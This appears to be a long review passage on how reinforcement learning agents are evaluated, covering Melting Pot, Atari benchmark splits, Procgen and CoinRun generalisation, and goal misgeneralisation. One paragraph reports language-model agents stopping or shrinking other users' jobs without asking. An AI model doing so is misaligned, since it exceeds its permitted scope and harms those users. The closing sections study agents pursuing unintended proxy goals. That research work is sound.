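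Agents can also benefit from learning from strangers. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) placed beginners in the same world as experts and found that standard agents mostly ignored the experts. A beginner that earns no reward during an episode learns almost nothing from it, even if it has just watched an expert open a door. The researchers added a second task, predicting the next image, so that agents could learn from what they saw without earning a reward. With suitable training, these agents could follow unfamiliar experts in new environments and did much better there than agents that had trained alone.

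### A standard test that researchers can leave out

In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios, and added games in which players have different roles. They kept the physical world familiar so that any difficulty would come from the other players. A high score would therefore not show that an agent could handle a new map.

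Contests have used the same approach. In the Melting Pot contest, according to *Beyond the high score* (2025), a score of 1 meant that an entry matched the best of the designers' own agents, and a score below 0 meant it did worse than the weakest. A 2024 contest called Concordia applied the approach to agents based on language models. Entrants could practise on some scenarios, but the organisers judged the agents on others they had kept back, according to *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025).

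Other researchers use the Melting Pot games without testing agents with strangers. *CoDreamer* (2024) presents agents that communicate while learning to predict their world, and compares them on four of the games. It leaves out the test scenarios because it studies cooperation within a team, not generalisation to new partners. That is reasonable, but it means a result "on Melting Pot" may involve only familiar partners.

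Computing time is another obstacle. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt nine social dilemmas, most of them from Melting Pot, to run on graphics processors. A billion steps of a simple two-player game took less than three hours, compared with about 150 hours or more for the original version on the same machine. They used the faster versions to study how much weight agents should give each other's rewards. The table gives average returns in the games the agents trained on.

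| Game | Only own reward counts | Others' rewards count half as much | All rewards count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,780 | 970 |
| Commons Harvest, open map | 67 | 283 | 420 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 741 | 726 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 299 | 505 |

Sharing rewards to some degree helped in every game, but full sharing wasn't always best. In Clean Up, agents did better when their own rewards still counted for more than other agents' rewards, perhaps because this made it easier to learn which actions were useful.

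Guo and colleagues also mixed cooperators trained with shared rewards and defectors trained with selfish ones. On the open map of Commons Harvest, a single defector severely reduced everyone else's returns. The cooperators had learned to leave apples on the patches so that more would grow, and they tended to keep holding back while the defector took the last ones. Their high returns in training had depended on all the other agents holding back too.

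### Language-model agents with different users

People now ask language-model agents to book appointments or run jobs in systems that other people's agents also use. These agents haven't spent millions of games adapting to one partner, but they still have trouble sharing. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving all the users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The agents in the table could message each other. Scores for the computing budget and software release are percentages of the best achievable result, and clinic scores are success rates.

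| Shared resource | Model | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Computing budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Software release | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar, facts spread over several calls | Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 70% |
| Clinic calendar, facts spread over several calls | Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 45% |

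Without messages, the teams sharing a computing budget reached only 7% and 2%. Larger teams also left more members idle. As the number of agents rose from four to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 never did. Episodes with such interference usually had higher total scores, so a result could be good for the group but bad for a user whose job was stopped.

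A coordinator sees every request, but that advantage can explain only part of the gap. In the clinic, at least one agent knew all the relevant facts for 80% of the urgent patients that Opus 5 teams failed to book in time. When Paliskara and colleagues told the agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call, the success rate across all clinic scenarios rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The agents evidently could do the task but did not settle on these rules by themselves.

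Agents built on the same model can also make choices that are too similar. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to spread their requests over shared resources to complete up to eight jobs. Groups based on the model Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. When every agent was also given the same number, the average fell to 5.12, but when each agent in a group was given a different number, it rose to 7.25. The overall share of requests for each resource hardly changed between these two conditions, so the improvement came from agents in the same group making different choices. Different numbers also helped groups based on Gemini, but not those based on Haiku, whose agents all chose the same resource every time.

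## Why did testing in the training environment become normal?

Researchers in the field have explained much of this habit. The theory of reinforcement learning has no separate test phase, the main Atari benchmark originally offered only one version of each game, and good experiments were expensive. Publicity and funding may also have contributed, but the evidence for this is mostly indirect.

### A theory with no test phase

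In the standard reinforcement learning problem, the agent has to find the policy with the highest expected return in one Markov decision process. The goal doesn't involve a second environment, so an agent that plays the first one perfectly has solved the problem, even by memorising it. In many versions, learning also never stops.

Zhang and colleagues write that researchers commonly report scores from the training environments because the formal reinforcement learning problem doesn't separate training from testing. This is an observation by people in the field, not a survey result.

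Machado and colleagues even see an advantage in having no test phase. They want agents to keep improving with experience, so they prefer to score agents during learning. An agent scored only afterwards could play badly throughout training to gather information, then switch to its best play for the test.

Even without a separate test phase, a training score can measure how well an agent copes with new situations. In DeepMind's random mazes, for example, A3C's training score measured its performance in mazes it hadn't seen before. A training score doesn't measure this when the environment keeps repeating itself, as the original Atari games did.

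The habit is also older than deep reinforcement learning. Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon trained by playing backgammon against itself, then faced strong human players on the same board and under the same rules. This was a natural way to test a backgammon program, and the dice kept games from repeating. Other researchers used small simulated problems such as Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) reports that by then it was common to run a method several times on one such problem and average the rewards. The Atari researchers inherited this custom. TD-Gammon's success may have helped to establish it, but this is only an inference.

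### An early warning

Whiteson and colleagues thought this custom was risky. They had already argued in *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning* that a method tuned to score well on a few environments may not do so even on similar ones. In 2011 they distinguished data overfitting, in which a trained policy fits the particular examples it has seen, from environment overfitting, in which the designer tunes the learning method itself too closely to one environment. In an extreme case, a program with the solution to Mountain Car written into it would outscore every program that had to learn the solution.

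Researchers believed that overfitting was rarely a concern in reinforcement learning, because a simulator can supply unlimited fresh data. Later results suggest this was too optimistic. Fresh data helps only if it differs from the old data, and a simulator with ten mazes can only supply more experience of the same ten.

To prevent environment overfitting, Whiteson and colleagues proposed testing methods on a "generalised environment", which is a set of environments Θ and a probability μ(θ) for each environment θ in it. The method's score is then

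score = Σ μ(θ) × (average reward the method earns while learning in θ)

In one task from the Reinforcement Learning Competitions, for example, an agent had to keep a helicopter hovering near a fixed point in an unknown wind that changed from trial to trial. Suppose the wind is calm in 75% of trials and strong in the rest. A method that earns 100 in calm air and 20 in strong wind averages 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80. One that earns 90 and 70 averages 85, although it would score lower than the first if both were tested only in calm air.

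Whiteson and colleagues showed experimentally that ordinary tests can miss a useful ability. Tile coding, a simple way to represent a situation, divides the range of each measurement, such as a car's speed, into cells. The designer normally has to know that range in advance, but an adaptive version finds it while learning. In a test on one environment, the adaptive version has no advantage because the designer can look up the range.

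The researchers therefore created variants of three standard problems by randomly rescaling and distorting the measurements. They tried 3,024 configurations of each method on 25 variants of each problem, then tested the best configuration on 100 others. On all three problems, the adaptive version did significantly better than a version with a single wide range. It roughly matched a "cheater" that knew the exact range for each variant. The researchers acknowledge designing this test to favour adaptation.

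The safest form of their proposal keeps the set of environments secret from designers, so a trusted outsider has to run the test. This is feasible in a competition but much harder in ordinary research, where people compare methods published years apart and the environments would have to stay secret just as long.

### Five games for tuning and 50 for testing

Bellemare and colleagues included a partial safeguard in the Arcade Learning Environment, which they introduced in 2013. They cited the 2011 paper and warned that training and evaluating on the same data "can grossly over-estimate the algorithm's performance". They chose Atari because its games were varied, interesting and made by other people. Researchers who design their own tests may unintentionally favour their own methods.

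They used five games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders) to choose settings such as the learning rate and to refine their methods. For the test set, they narrowed Wikipedia's list of 381 Atari games to 123 that met conditions such as having a single-player mode and running in the emulator, then picked 50 at random. Ideally, researchers would run a finished method on the test games only once and change nothing afterwards.

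The split revealed a weakness in DISCO, a method that tries to detect objects on the screen. DISCO did reasonably well on the tuning games, scoring 755 points on Asterix compared with 987 for the best of the other learning methods. It did much worse on the test games. On Zaxxon, for example, it scored 70, while the best method scored 3,365.

But the split between training and testing games tested only the learning method. On each of the 50 test games, the program learned from scratch for 5,000 episodes, then played another 500 episodes of the same game with learning switched off. Each policy was therefore tested on the game it had trained on. The testing games were "unseen" only in the sense that the method had not been developed on them, which was later true of most of DQN's games too.

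Testing a trained policy on a variant of its own game would have been fairer. Many Atari cartridges contained such variants, but the emulator could run games only in their default mode and difficulty until Machado and colleagues released a new version. Researchers could have altered the games in other ways, but the standard tool did not make this easy.

Other evidence suggests that the emulator's design influenced what people studied. *CALE* (2024) describes how the emulator's fixed list of joystick actions had a "rather profound impact" on research, with researchers testing some kinds of agent, often based on Q-learning, mainly on Atari. This evidence concerns actions, but it makes it more likely that the lack of variants shaped research too.

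### How researchers used the split

Machado and colleagues reviewed the field after hundreds of papers had used the emulator, and found that researchers applied the split inconsistently. Some chose their settings using all the games, while others, including the UNREAL team, tuned them separately for each game.

The papers also differed in how they measured training. Some counted episodes and others counted frames, which matters because good players survive longer and so get more practice per episode. Some ended a training episode when the agent lost a life, and others waited until the game was over. There were several ways to report the final score:

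| Score reported | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Average after training, with learning switched off | Hides how quickly the agent learned |
| Best version saved during training | Hides later collapses and favours lucky results |
| Average over the whole of training | Can't separate steady progress from unstable learning |
| Average over the last episodes of training | Has no separate test |

Machado and colleagues recommended the last of these. None of the four measures how well the agent would play a different game or a changed version of the same one.

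They wrote that researchers would ideally evaluate agents on entirely new problems, but that this was "of course impractical". They recommended the split between tuning and test games as the next best option. Leading researchers therefore knew about the limitation and accepted it for practical reasons.

### What made new tests expensive?

Machado and colleagues ran DQN five times on each of 60 games, which took roughly 31 years of game time in total. They give the amount of computation required as one reason why researchers compared new results with published scores obtained under different conditions instead of rerunning the older methods.

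Faster computers have not solved the problem, because experiments have grown too. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers now commonly test large agents on dozens of tasks, with about 30 days of experience on each. Experiments of this size often leave too little computing time for the repeated runs that statistics require. *Position* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) concludes that rigorous benchmarking often takes too much computing to be practical, and that this is one reason poor practice persists.

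However, most of this expense comes from training, and a trained policy needs far less computing to play a changed game. Delfosse and colleagues used about 180 hours of graphics-processor time for the training runs in their main results and two hours to test agents on modified games. Computing costs therefore explain the small number of repeated runs better than they explain the lack of tests on new versions.

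Building the new versions can take much more work. For JAXtari, Delfosse and colleagues rewrote each game by hand and used language models to check the code against the original manuals. People also played the old and new versions side by side. Comparing agents with human players adds more work, since each variant needs its own human scores.

This effort probably discouraged researchers, though this is an inference. It can't explain every case, because once someone has written a maze generator, for example, producing another unseen maze takes almost no work.

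### Scoreboards and comparable results

In 2016, OpenAI released OpenAI Gym, a collection of environments that made it much easier to run and compare reinforcement learning methods. Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016), in *OpenAI Gym*, explain why its public scoreboards had no hidden test. The organisers of a supervised learning contest can keep the correct answers secret, but in reinforcement learning they would have to run each person's code on unseen environments, "which would be computationally expensive". This would be especially true if the program had to learn each new environment from scratch.

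Gym relied on peer review, asking users to describe their method and settings and link to their code so that others could judge whether the method had overfitted. Brockman and colleagues said its scoreboards were meant to encourage sharing, not competition.

Gym also gave each environment a version number, such as CartPole-v0 for the first version of a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Any change to the task would produce a new number, so scores under one name always referred to the same task. This made methods easier to compare, but a new test had no earlier scores to compare with, which gave researchers a reason to stay with the old tasks.

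*Gymnasium* (2024), which presents Gym's successor, describes Gym as the de facto standard for deep reinforcement learning. Gym appeared after DQN, so it can't have started the habit of testing agents where they were trained, but it probably helped to spread it by making scores from the training environment easy to produce and share. Brockman and colleagues wrote of Gym that "right now, the tasks are meant to be solved from scratch", and planned to add sequences of tasks to study how learning on one helps with the next.

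### Did publicity matter?

A victory over a champion is easy for outsiders to understand only if the game is familiar. If Lee Sedol had lost at a variant of Go that DeepMind had just invented, the result would have meant much less. The Atari results also relied on human scores from the standard games.

Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, argues that "superhuman" results encouraged researchers to show what agents could achieve, often with less attention to understanding how they learn. Castro works at Google DeepMind and writes from experience, but doesn't measure the effect.

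There is less evidence that journals, the press or funders encouraged same-environment testing. *Nature* published the DQN, AlphaGo and AlphaStar results, so such testing did not prevent publication. But *Science* also published a landmark result with a stricter test, the Capture the Flag study, which tested agents on unseen maps.

### "Train on the test set"

The criticism became more direct in 2018, when Nichol, Pfau and colleagues wrote in *Gotta Learn Fast* that research in the field "tends to 'train on the test set'". They blamed popular benchmarks, including the Atari one, for being poorly suited to measuring generalisation between similar tasks. Atari games differ so much that practice on one may not help much with the next. Nichol and colleagues called for separate training and test environments, and used levels of the Sonic the Hedgehog games to build a benchmark with this split.

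*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019), also from OpenAI, introduced the game CoinRun for the same purpose. John Schulman co-authored both papers and the original Gym paper, so some of the criticism came from people who had helped build the standard tools.

Regularisation methods such as dropout were standard in supervised learning but less common in deep reinforcement learning. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that this was because the methods have no visible benefit when the training and test environments are the same.

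Farebrother and colleagues' results support this explanation. Regularisation usually helped DQN on changed versions of Atari games but lowered its scores on the standard ones. A researcher who looked only at the standard games would have had good reason to leave regularisation out.

The proposed remedies don't all test the same thing:

| Proposal | What researchers hold out | Learning in the held-out environment |
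|---|---|---|
| Generalised environments | Environments drawn from a known or secret set | Yes, from scratch |
| Atari split | 50 games | Yes, from scratch |
| Sonic benchmark | 11 levels | Yes, for 1 million steps |
| CoinRun | Levels from the same generator | None |

Generalised environments and the Atari split test whether a learning method works on problems nobody tuned it for. The Sonic benchmark tests whether earlier training helps an agent learn a new level quickly. Of these four, only CoinRun tests what a trained policy can do in a new level without further learning.

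### When is the training environment the right place to test?

If the goal is to play one particular game, it makes sense to test an agent on that game. Whiteson and colleagues therefore use "fitting" for specialising in the environments where people intend to use a method, even if it then does worse elsewhere. They call it "overfitting" when a method specialises in the test at the expense of those environments. A Go program that can't play on a differently shaped board has not overfitted if its designers only wanted it to play standard Go.

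Whiteson and colleagues add that an agent facing only one fully known environment may not need to learn, because it could calculate the best policy from the rules. But exact calculation is impossible in a game as large as Go, so learning is still useful there.

Measuring how fast an agent learns a game also requires testing it on that game, as the Atari 100k benchmark does. Brockman and colleagues wanted Gym to emphasise learning speed as well as final scores, because a team with enough computing power can raise the final score by training longer. Researchers should still choose the method's settings on other games, or the apparent speed may partly reflect their own tuning on the test games.

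Even memorisation can be useful. Zhang and colleagues compare it to human muscle memory, which lets people perform familiar actions without thinking about each step. A person who can ride a bicycle may still need months to learn to ride one with reversed steering. People can usually notice when a habit has failed and start to relearn it, but the trained game agents could not do this once their networks were fixed.

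Familiar benchmarks also help research. Plaat credits Gym and the Arcade Learning Environment with much of the field's progress, because researchers could see clearly which ideas worked. Castro adds that reviewers can judge results better when they know a benchmark well, and that researchers who build a new one to study a particular ability may bias it. Delfosse and colleagues, who favour tests on modified games, accept that some modifications change the goal or difficulty so much that the results are hard to interpret.

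These arguments support using same-environment tests to measure how well an agent plays a particular game or how fast it learns. They don't justify concluding from a high score that the agent could handle a different version of the game. A high average score may not even show that one method is generally better than another. When Castro compared DQN with its successor Rainbow on different subsets of Atari games, their ranking could change dramatically with the choice of games.

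### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Atari researchers still commonly test agents in the environment where they trained them, although the evidence for this comes from researchers' descriptions and individual papers, not from a count. Castro writes that researchers now use separate games for tuning and testing less often, and present results on a single set of games. Delfosse and colleagues describe the Arcade Learning Environment as the most-used benchmark in reinforcement learning as of October 2026.

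Several recent studies tested agents in the environments where they had trained. In November 2026, Feigenbaum and colleagues presented a five-network agent that played the same Atari games it had learned on. Guo and colleagues reported returns in the social dilemmas where their agents had trained.

Some of the inconsistencies that Machado and colleagues found also remain. They recommended that training episodes end only when the game is over. Castro found that two popular software libraries follow this rule by default, while two others end the episode when the agent loses a life. This choice can greatly affect scores. Delfosse and colleagues trained their own agents with sticky actions switched off, even though they were studying robustness.

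Tests on held-out environments are easier to find in research on language-model agents. *ATLaS* (2025) reports results on ten environments in the training data, including a shopping website and text games, and on four outside it. Huang and Xiao used unseen maps to test StarCraft programs written by language models.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends separating training and test data by environment, not just by task. But its minimum standard for an agent trained on WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, is testing on new tasks from the same benchmark. It recommends testing on different websites only as an ideal, so an agent could meet the minimum standard while being tested only on the sites it had trained on.

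## How do agents fare on levels they have never seen?

Agents trained on a few levels usually do badly on new ones, even if they play the training levels perfectly. With thousands of training levels from one generator, the generalisation gap (the training score minus the held-out score) often almost disappears. The agents can still fail when new levels break a pattern that held throughout training. DeepMind tested A3C on new random mazes in 2016, but every episode used a new maze, so the results couldn't show how many training levels an agent needs to do well on new ones. Several groups began to measure this in 2018.

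### Perfect scores on ten mazes

Zhang and colleagues trained A3C agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 small grid mazes, in which some objects add points and others subtract them. Throughout training, an extra worker played held-out mazes with the latest version of the network, without contributing to its learning.

They also ran a version in which memorising was the only way to do well. In each training maze, every object had a 50% chance of having its reward reversed, so that a good object became a bad one. The reversals stayed the same whenever that maze came up, but they followed no rule that an agent could apply to other mazes. The table gives the average reward on the simplest type of maze for the three agents that did best in training. The maximum is 2.1.

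| Training mazes | Normal rewards, training | Normal rewards, new mazes | Random rewards, training | Random rewards, new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, all four groups had the same perfect training score, so that score could not be used to predict how they would do in new mazes. The results with random rewards show that a network of this size can memorise about 1,000 mazes almost completely. But agents with the same network and 1,000 normal mazes learned something that worked in nearly every maze, so the random-reward results don't show that agents memorise whenever they can.

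Agents with convolutional networks did better in new mazes than agents with fully connected ones, scoring 2.0 against 1.6 after training on 1,000 mazes. A convolutional network processes an object the same way wherever it appears, which suits a game where an object's value doesn't depend on its position.

### Why randomness did not expose the memorisers

Sticky actions, which make a game sometimes repeat the previous action, had ruined the scores of the Brute, a program that replays memorised moves in Atari games. Zhang and colleagues tested agents that had overfitted to their training mazes. They made the game repeat the previous action 25% of the time, started the agents from random positions, or did both. The agents still scored high in their training mazes but did badly in new ones.

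A repeated action moves the agent only a square or so off its route, and its network can usually steer it back. The facts the agent has memorised about a particular maze, such as which objects are worth collecting, are still true after a small detour and become useless only in a new maze.

Adding randomness during training did little to prevent the problem either. Random starts slightly improved scores in new mazes, and sticky actions gave similar results, but agents trained on few mazes could still memorise random rewards almost perfectly.

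### Sonic and a million steps of practice

Nichol and colleagues took 58 levels, all designed by people, from three commercial Sonic the Hedgehog games and held out 11. The held-out levels mostly contain familiar objects and scenery in new layouts. A player earns up to 9,000 points for reaching the end of a level and up to 1,000 more for speed. Running right usually raises the score, but in some places the player must first go back a long way.

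Agents could practise on each held-out level for a million steps, or about 18 hours of play, so this was not a zero-shot test. Their score was the average over all that practice. Four people practised on the training levels for two hours and then played each held-out level for one hour.

| Player | Earlier practice on the training levels | Average score on the held-out levels |
|---|---|---|
| People | Yes | 7,438 |
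| PPO | Yes | 3,128 |
| Rainbow | Yes | 2,969 |
| Rainbow | No | 2,749 |
| Script that ignores the screen | No | 1,904 |
| PPO | No | 1,489 |

Training on other levels first more than doubled PPO's score but raised Rainbow's by only 8%. The best agent still scored less than half as much as people, who had far less time on each level. Without the earlier training, PPO scored lower than a script that tries out moves and increasingly replays the sequences that scored best. The script did better even though the game sometimes delayed an action by one frame.

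Practice on the training levels mainly gave PPO a head start in learning the held-out ones. Without practice on the held-out levels, its score there hardly rose after the first few million steps of training. After about 50 million steps, further progress on the training levels no longer improved its score on the held-out levels, even when it could practice on them. This is unsurprising with only 47 training levels, since Zhang and colleagues had found large gaps between training and test performance with 100 much simpler mazes.

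### How many levels are enough?

Cobbe and colleagues removed the shortage of levels by building CoinRun, a platform game whose generator can produce billions of levels of varying difficulty. The player starts on the far left of a level and has to reach a coin on the far right, avoiding pits and monsters. The coin is the only reward.

Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, or on a new level every episode, about two million in all. Every agent trained for 256 million steps and then played 10,000 episodes on the full range of levels with no further learning. They used two networks, DQN's and a deeper one from the agent IMPALA, and repeated each experiment five times. The table gives the percentage of levels the agents solved.

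| Training levels | DQN's network, training | DQN's network, new levels | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| New level every episode | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With DQN's network, the gap between scores on training levels and new levels was 32.7 percentage points after training on 100 levels, 11.8 after 4,000 and still 1.7 after 16,000. The agent trained on 100 levels had the highest training score but did worst on new levels, because 100 levels are easier to memorise than 16,000.

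The deeper network made no difference with 100 levels but nearly closed the gap with 4,000. In CoinRun, then, a bigger network generalised better even though it can memorise more. Witty and colleagues had found the reverse in Amidar, where a smaller network coped somewhat better with changes. Their agents had trained from a single starting state, which gave a larger network little variety to learn from.

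The number of levels needed also depends on the game. Cobbe and colleagues tested agents with memory in mazes of up to 25 by 25 squares, where an agent sees only the part nearest to it. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those mazes and 68% of new ones. The gap was still almost 12 percentage points with 16,000 training mazes, and closed only with 128,000. Dhiman and colleagues trained their navigation agents on at most 1,000 mazes. This may be one reason those agents never learned to use a maze's layout, although the two environments differ in many ways.

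### What helps besides more levels

To see what else reduces overfitting, Cobbe and colleagues kept the training set at 500 CoinRun levels and tried several methods from supervised learning. L2 regularisation and dropout, which Farebrother and colleagues had tested on Atari games, both narrowed the gap between training and test performance, though dropout helped less. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using the average and spread of each batch of examples, also narrowed the gap.

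Data augmentation also helped. The researchers covered random rectangles of each image with random colours, so the network couldn't depend on any one patch of the screen. Combining augmentation, batch normalisation and L2 regularisation worked only slightly better than using one alone, perhaps because they all correct much the same problem.

The most effective change was to add randomness during training, either by replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones or by increasing the bonus for varied behaviour. The studies differed in several ways, which may explain why this seems to contradict the maze results. Zhang and colleagues mostly tested whether randomness stopped agents from memorising meaningless rewards or revealed that they had. Cobbe and colleagues measured scores on new levels of a regular game, where random actions take the agent to places it would otherwise never visit.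 They expected the benefit to vary a lot between games.

### Procgen's 16 games

One game isn't enough to show whether a pattern is general, so *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games that includes CoinRun. Its generators vary the layout, the artwork, and the position and timing of objects. The researchers trained PPO agents on each game for 200 million steps, using sets of 100 to 100,000 levels.

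Agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost every game, and needed as many as 10,000 training levels to score as well on new levels as on those they had trained on. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels also raised training scores, whereas in supervised learning more examples usually make a training set harder to fit. The researchers think a large set of levels works as a natural curriculum, in which skills learned on easy levels help the agent with hard ones.

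Another experiment imitated the way Atari agents train. The agent always began on the same first level and moved on only when it succeeded, so it saw the levels in a fixed order and rarely got past the twentieth. In most games, agents became competent on the early levels, and an ordinary score would have shown steady progress throughout. But when the researchers tested the agents on randomly chosen levels, almost nothing they had learned worked.

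Larger networks again learned faster and did better on new levels, while DQN's small network almost completely failed to learn. In some games, the gap between scores on training levels and new levels was small only because agents played badly on both.

### When a few variations are enough

Reinforcement learning agents do not always need thousands of training levels. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, studied simple control problems in which the random seed sets only the starting position or the target. They trained agents on 1 to 100 seeds and tested them on 100 others.

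About ten seeds were enough for Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, and five were enough for a simulated arm that throws a ball into a box. In the pole-balancing task, the researchers saw overfitting when the agent worked from images, but not in the usual version, where it receives four measurements such as the pole's angle.

These problems need few examples because little changes from one seed to the next. When the researchers added four more boxes to the throwing task and told agents which one to aim for, agents trained on 100 seeds still overfitted. In another task, the agent uncovered parts of a photograph or a handwritten digit until it could name the subject, and a gap between training and test performance remained even with 10,000 training images.

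*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) varied the physics of six control problems, including pole-balancing and two simulated walking robots, by changing properties such as the length of the pole or the friction in the robots' joints. Agents trained with these properties either fixed or varied within a moderate range. The hardest tests used values outside that range.

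The researchers compared two ordinary methods, PPO and A2C (a version of A3C whose copies update together), with two methods designed for generalisation. EPOpt trains mainly on the episodes where the agent did worst. RL² gives the agent a memory that lasts for two episodes, so it can work out the current physics and adapt. The table gives average success rates over all six problems. "Similar conditions" means training and testing on the same moderate range. The last column combines three tests on conditions that training did not cover.

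| Method | Fixed conditions | Similar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| PPO | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85% | 85% | 59% |
| RL² with A2C | 46% | 46% | 34% |
| RL² with PPO | 22% | 30% | 21% |

The figure for unfamiliar conditions is the geometric mean of the three success rates, which is the cube root of their product. A very low rate pulls it down more than it would an ordinary average. For example, rates of 80%, 40% and 20% have a geometric mean of 40% and an ordinary average of about 47%.

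The table only partly supports Packer and colleagues' conclusion that the ordinary methods, when trained on varied conditions, generalise better overall than the specialised ones. EPOpt with PPO had the highest score in similar conditions and beat plain PPO in unfamiliar ones, though its gains came from the three problems where actions are continuous forces instead of a choice between a few options. EPOpt with A2C usually failed to learn even the fixed version, so its results are little evidence of how well it generalises. RL² also usually failed to learn the fixed version, partly because it needs a kind of network that PPO also did badly with.

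### Overfitting to the generator

If the same generator makes an agent's training levels and the new levels it is tested on, both sets may share patterns that other levels lack. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) checked for this by training agents on generated levels and testing them on levels designed by people.

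One study used simplified versions of four arcade games. Agents trained on a single human-designed level of Zelda, a dungeon game, scored about 7 out of 8 on that level and close to zero on the game's other four levels. Training on four levels raised the score on the fifth to only 1.9.

The researchers then generated a new level for every episode. In one version of the training, levels started easy, then became 1% harder after each win and 1% easier after each loss. In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers to reach a goal, agents trained only on hard levels never learned to win. Agents that started with easy levels won 57% of new hard levels from the generator, but none of the five human-designed levels.

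One of those levels has a river in the starting row, which the generator never produces. The other four looked more like generated levels, and Justesen and colleagues couldn't fully explain why agents failed on them too. In Solarfox, a game about collecting gems while dodging fireballs, agents did about as well on human-designed levels as on generated ones. How agents do on human-designed levels therefore depends on how well the generator covers the levels people might make.

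### Running past the coin

CoinRun's generator always puts the coin at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 100,000 such levels, enough to close the ordinary gap in performance between training levels and unseen ones, and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still jumped over pits and avoided monsters, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

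The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent keeps its abilities in a changed environment but behaves as if it were pursuing a different reward from the one its designers chose. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies, gets stuck or does nothing sensible. Here the intended reward is for reaching the coin, but the agent appears to pursue a reward for moving right. The two rewards favour almost the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in the test.

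To make "appears to pursue" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path, τ. The policy shows goal misgeneralisation if its test reward is low and, on average,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

The left side is the probability of the path if an agent heading for some goal produced it, averaged over many possible goals. The right side is its probability if a mechanical rule with no goal produced it, averaged over many such rules. The researchers calculated both for paths they had constructed in a small grid. The goal-seeking explanation fitted far better for a path that led efficiently to the goal's old location, while the mechanical explanation fitted slightly better for a path that wandered at random. The calculation is too demanding for a game like CoinRun, so the researchers judged those agents by their behaviour.

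They found the same kind of failure in other altered Procgen games:

- An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.
- An agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to follow the colour and not the shape.
- An agent earned points by opening chests with keys, and trained where keys were scarce. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

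### Had the agent really learned the wrong goal?

How often an agent gets the coin is a poor measure of what it is aiming for, because an agent that runs right will often bump into the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.1% of 50,000 levels. A program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.5%. They suggest that the 3.6-percentage-point difference came from the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

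For a stricter comparison, Langosco and colleagues estimated how often their agent would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. The agent missed the visible coin less often than that, so the coin seems to have influenced its behaviour somewhat, and saying the agent "ignored the coin" is a slight exaggeration.

It's also unclear that the agent had one definite goal. PPO, like A3C, has a critic that estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent's critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, with the highest values beside the final wall. When they made the wall passable, the agent went straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, moving away from the place its critic rated highest. Moving right describes the agent's behaviour well, but its critic had apparently learned to value the wall.

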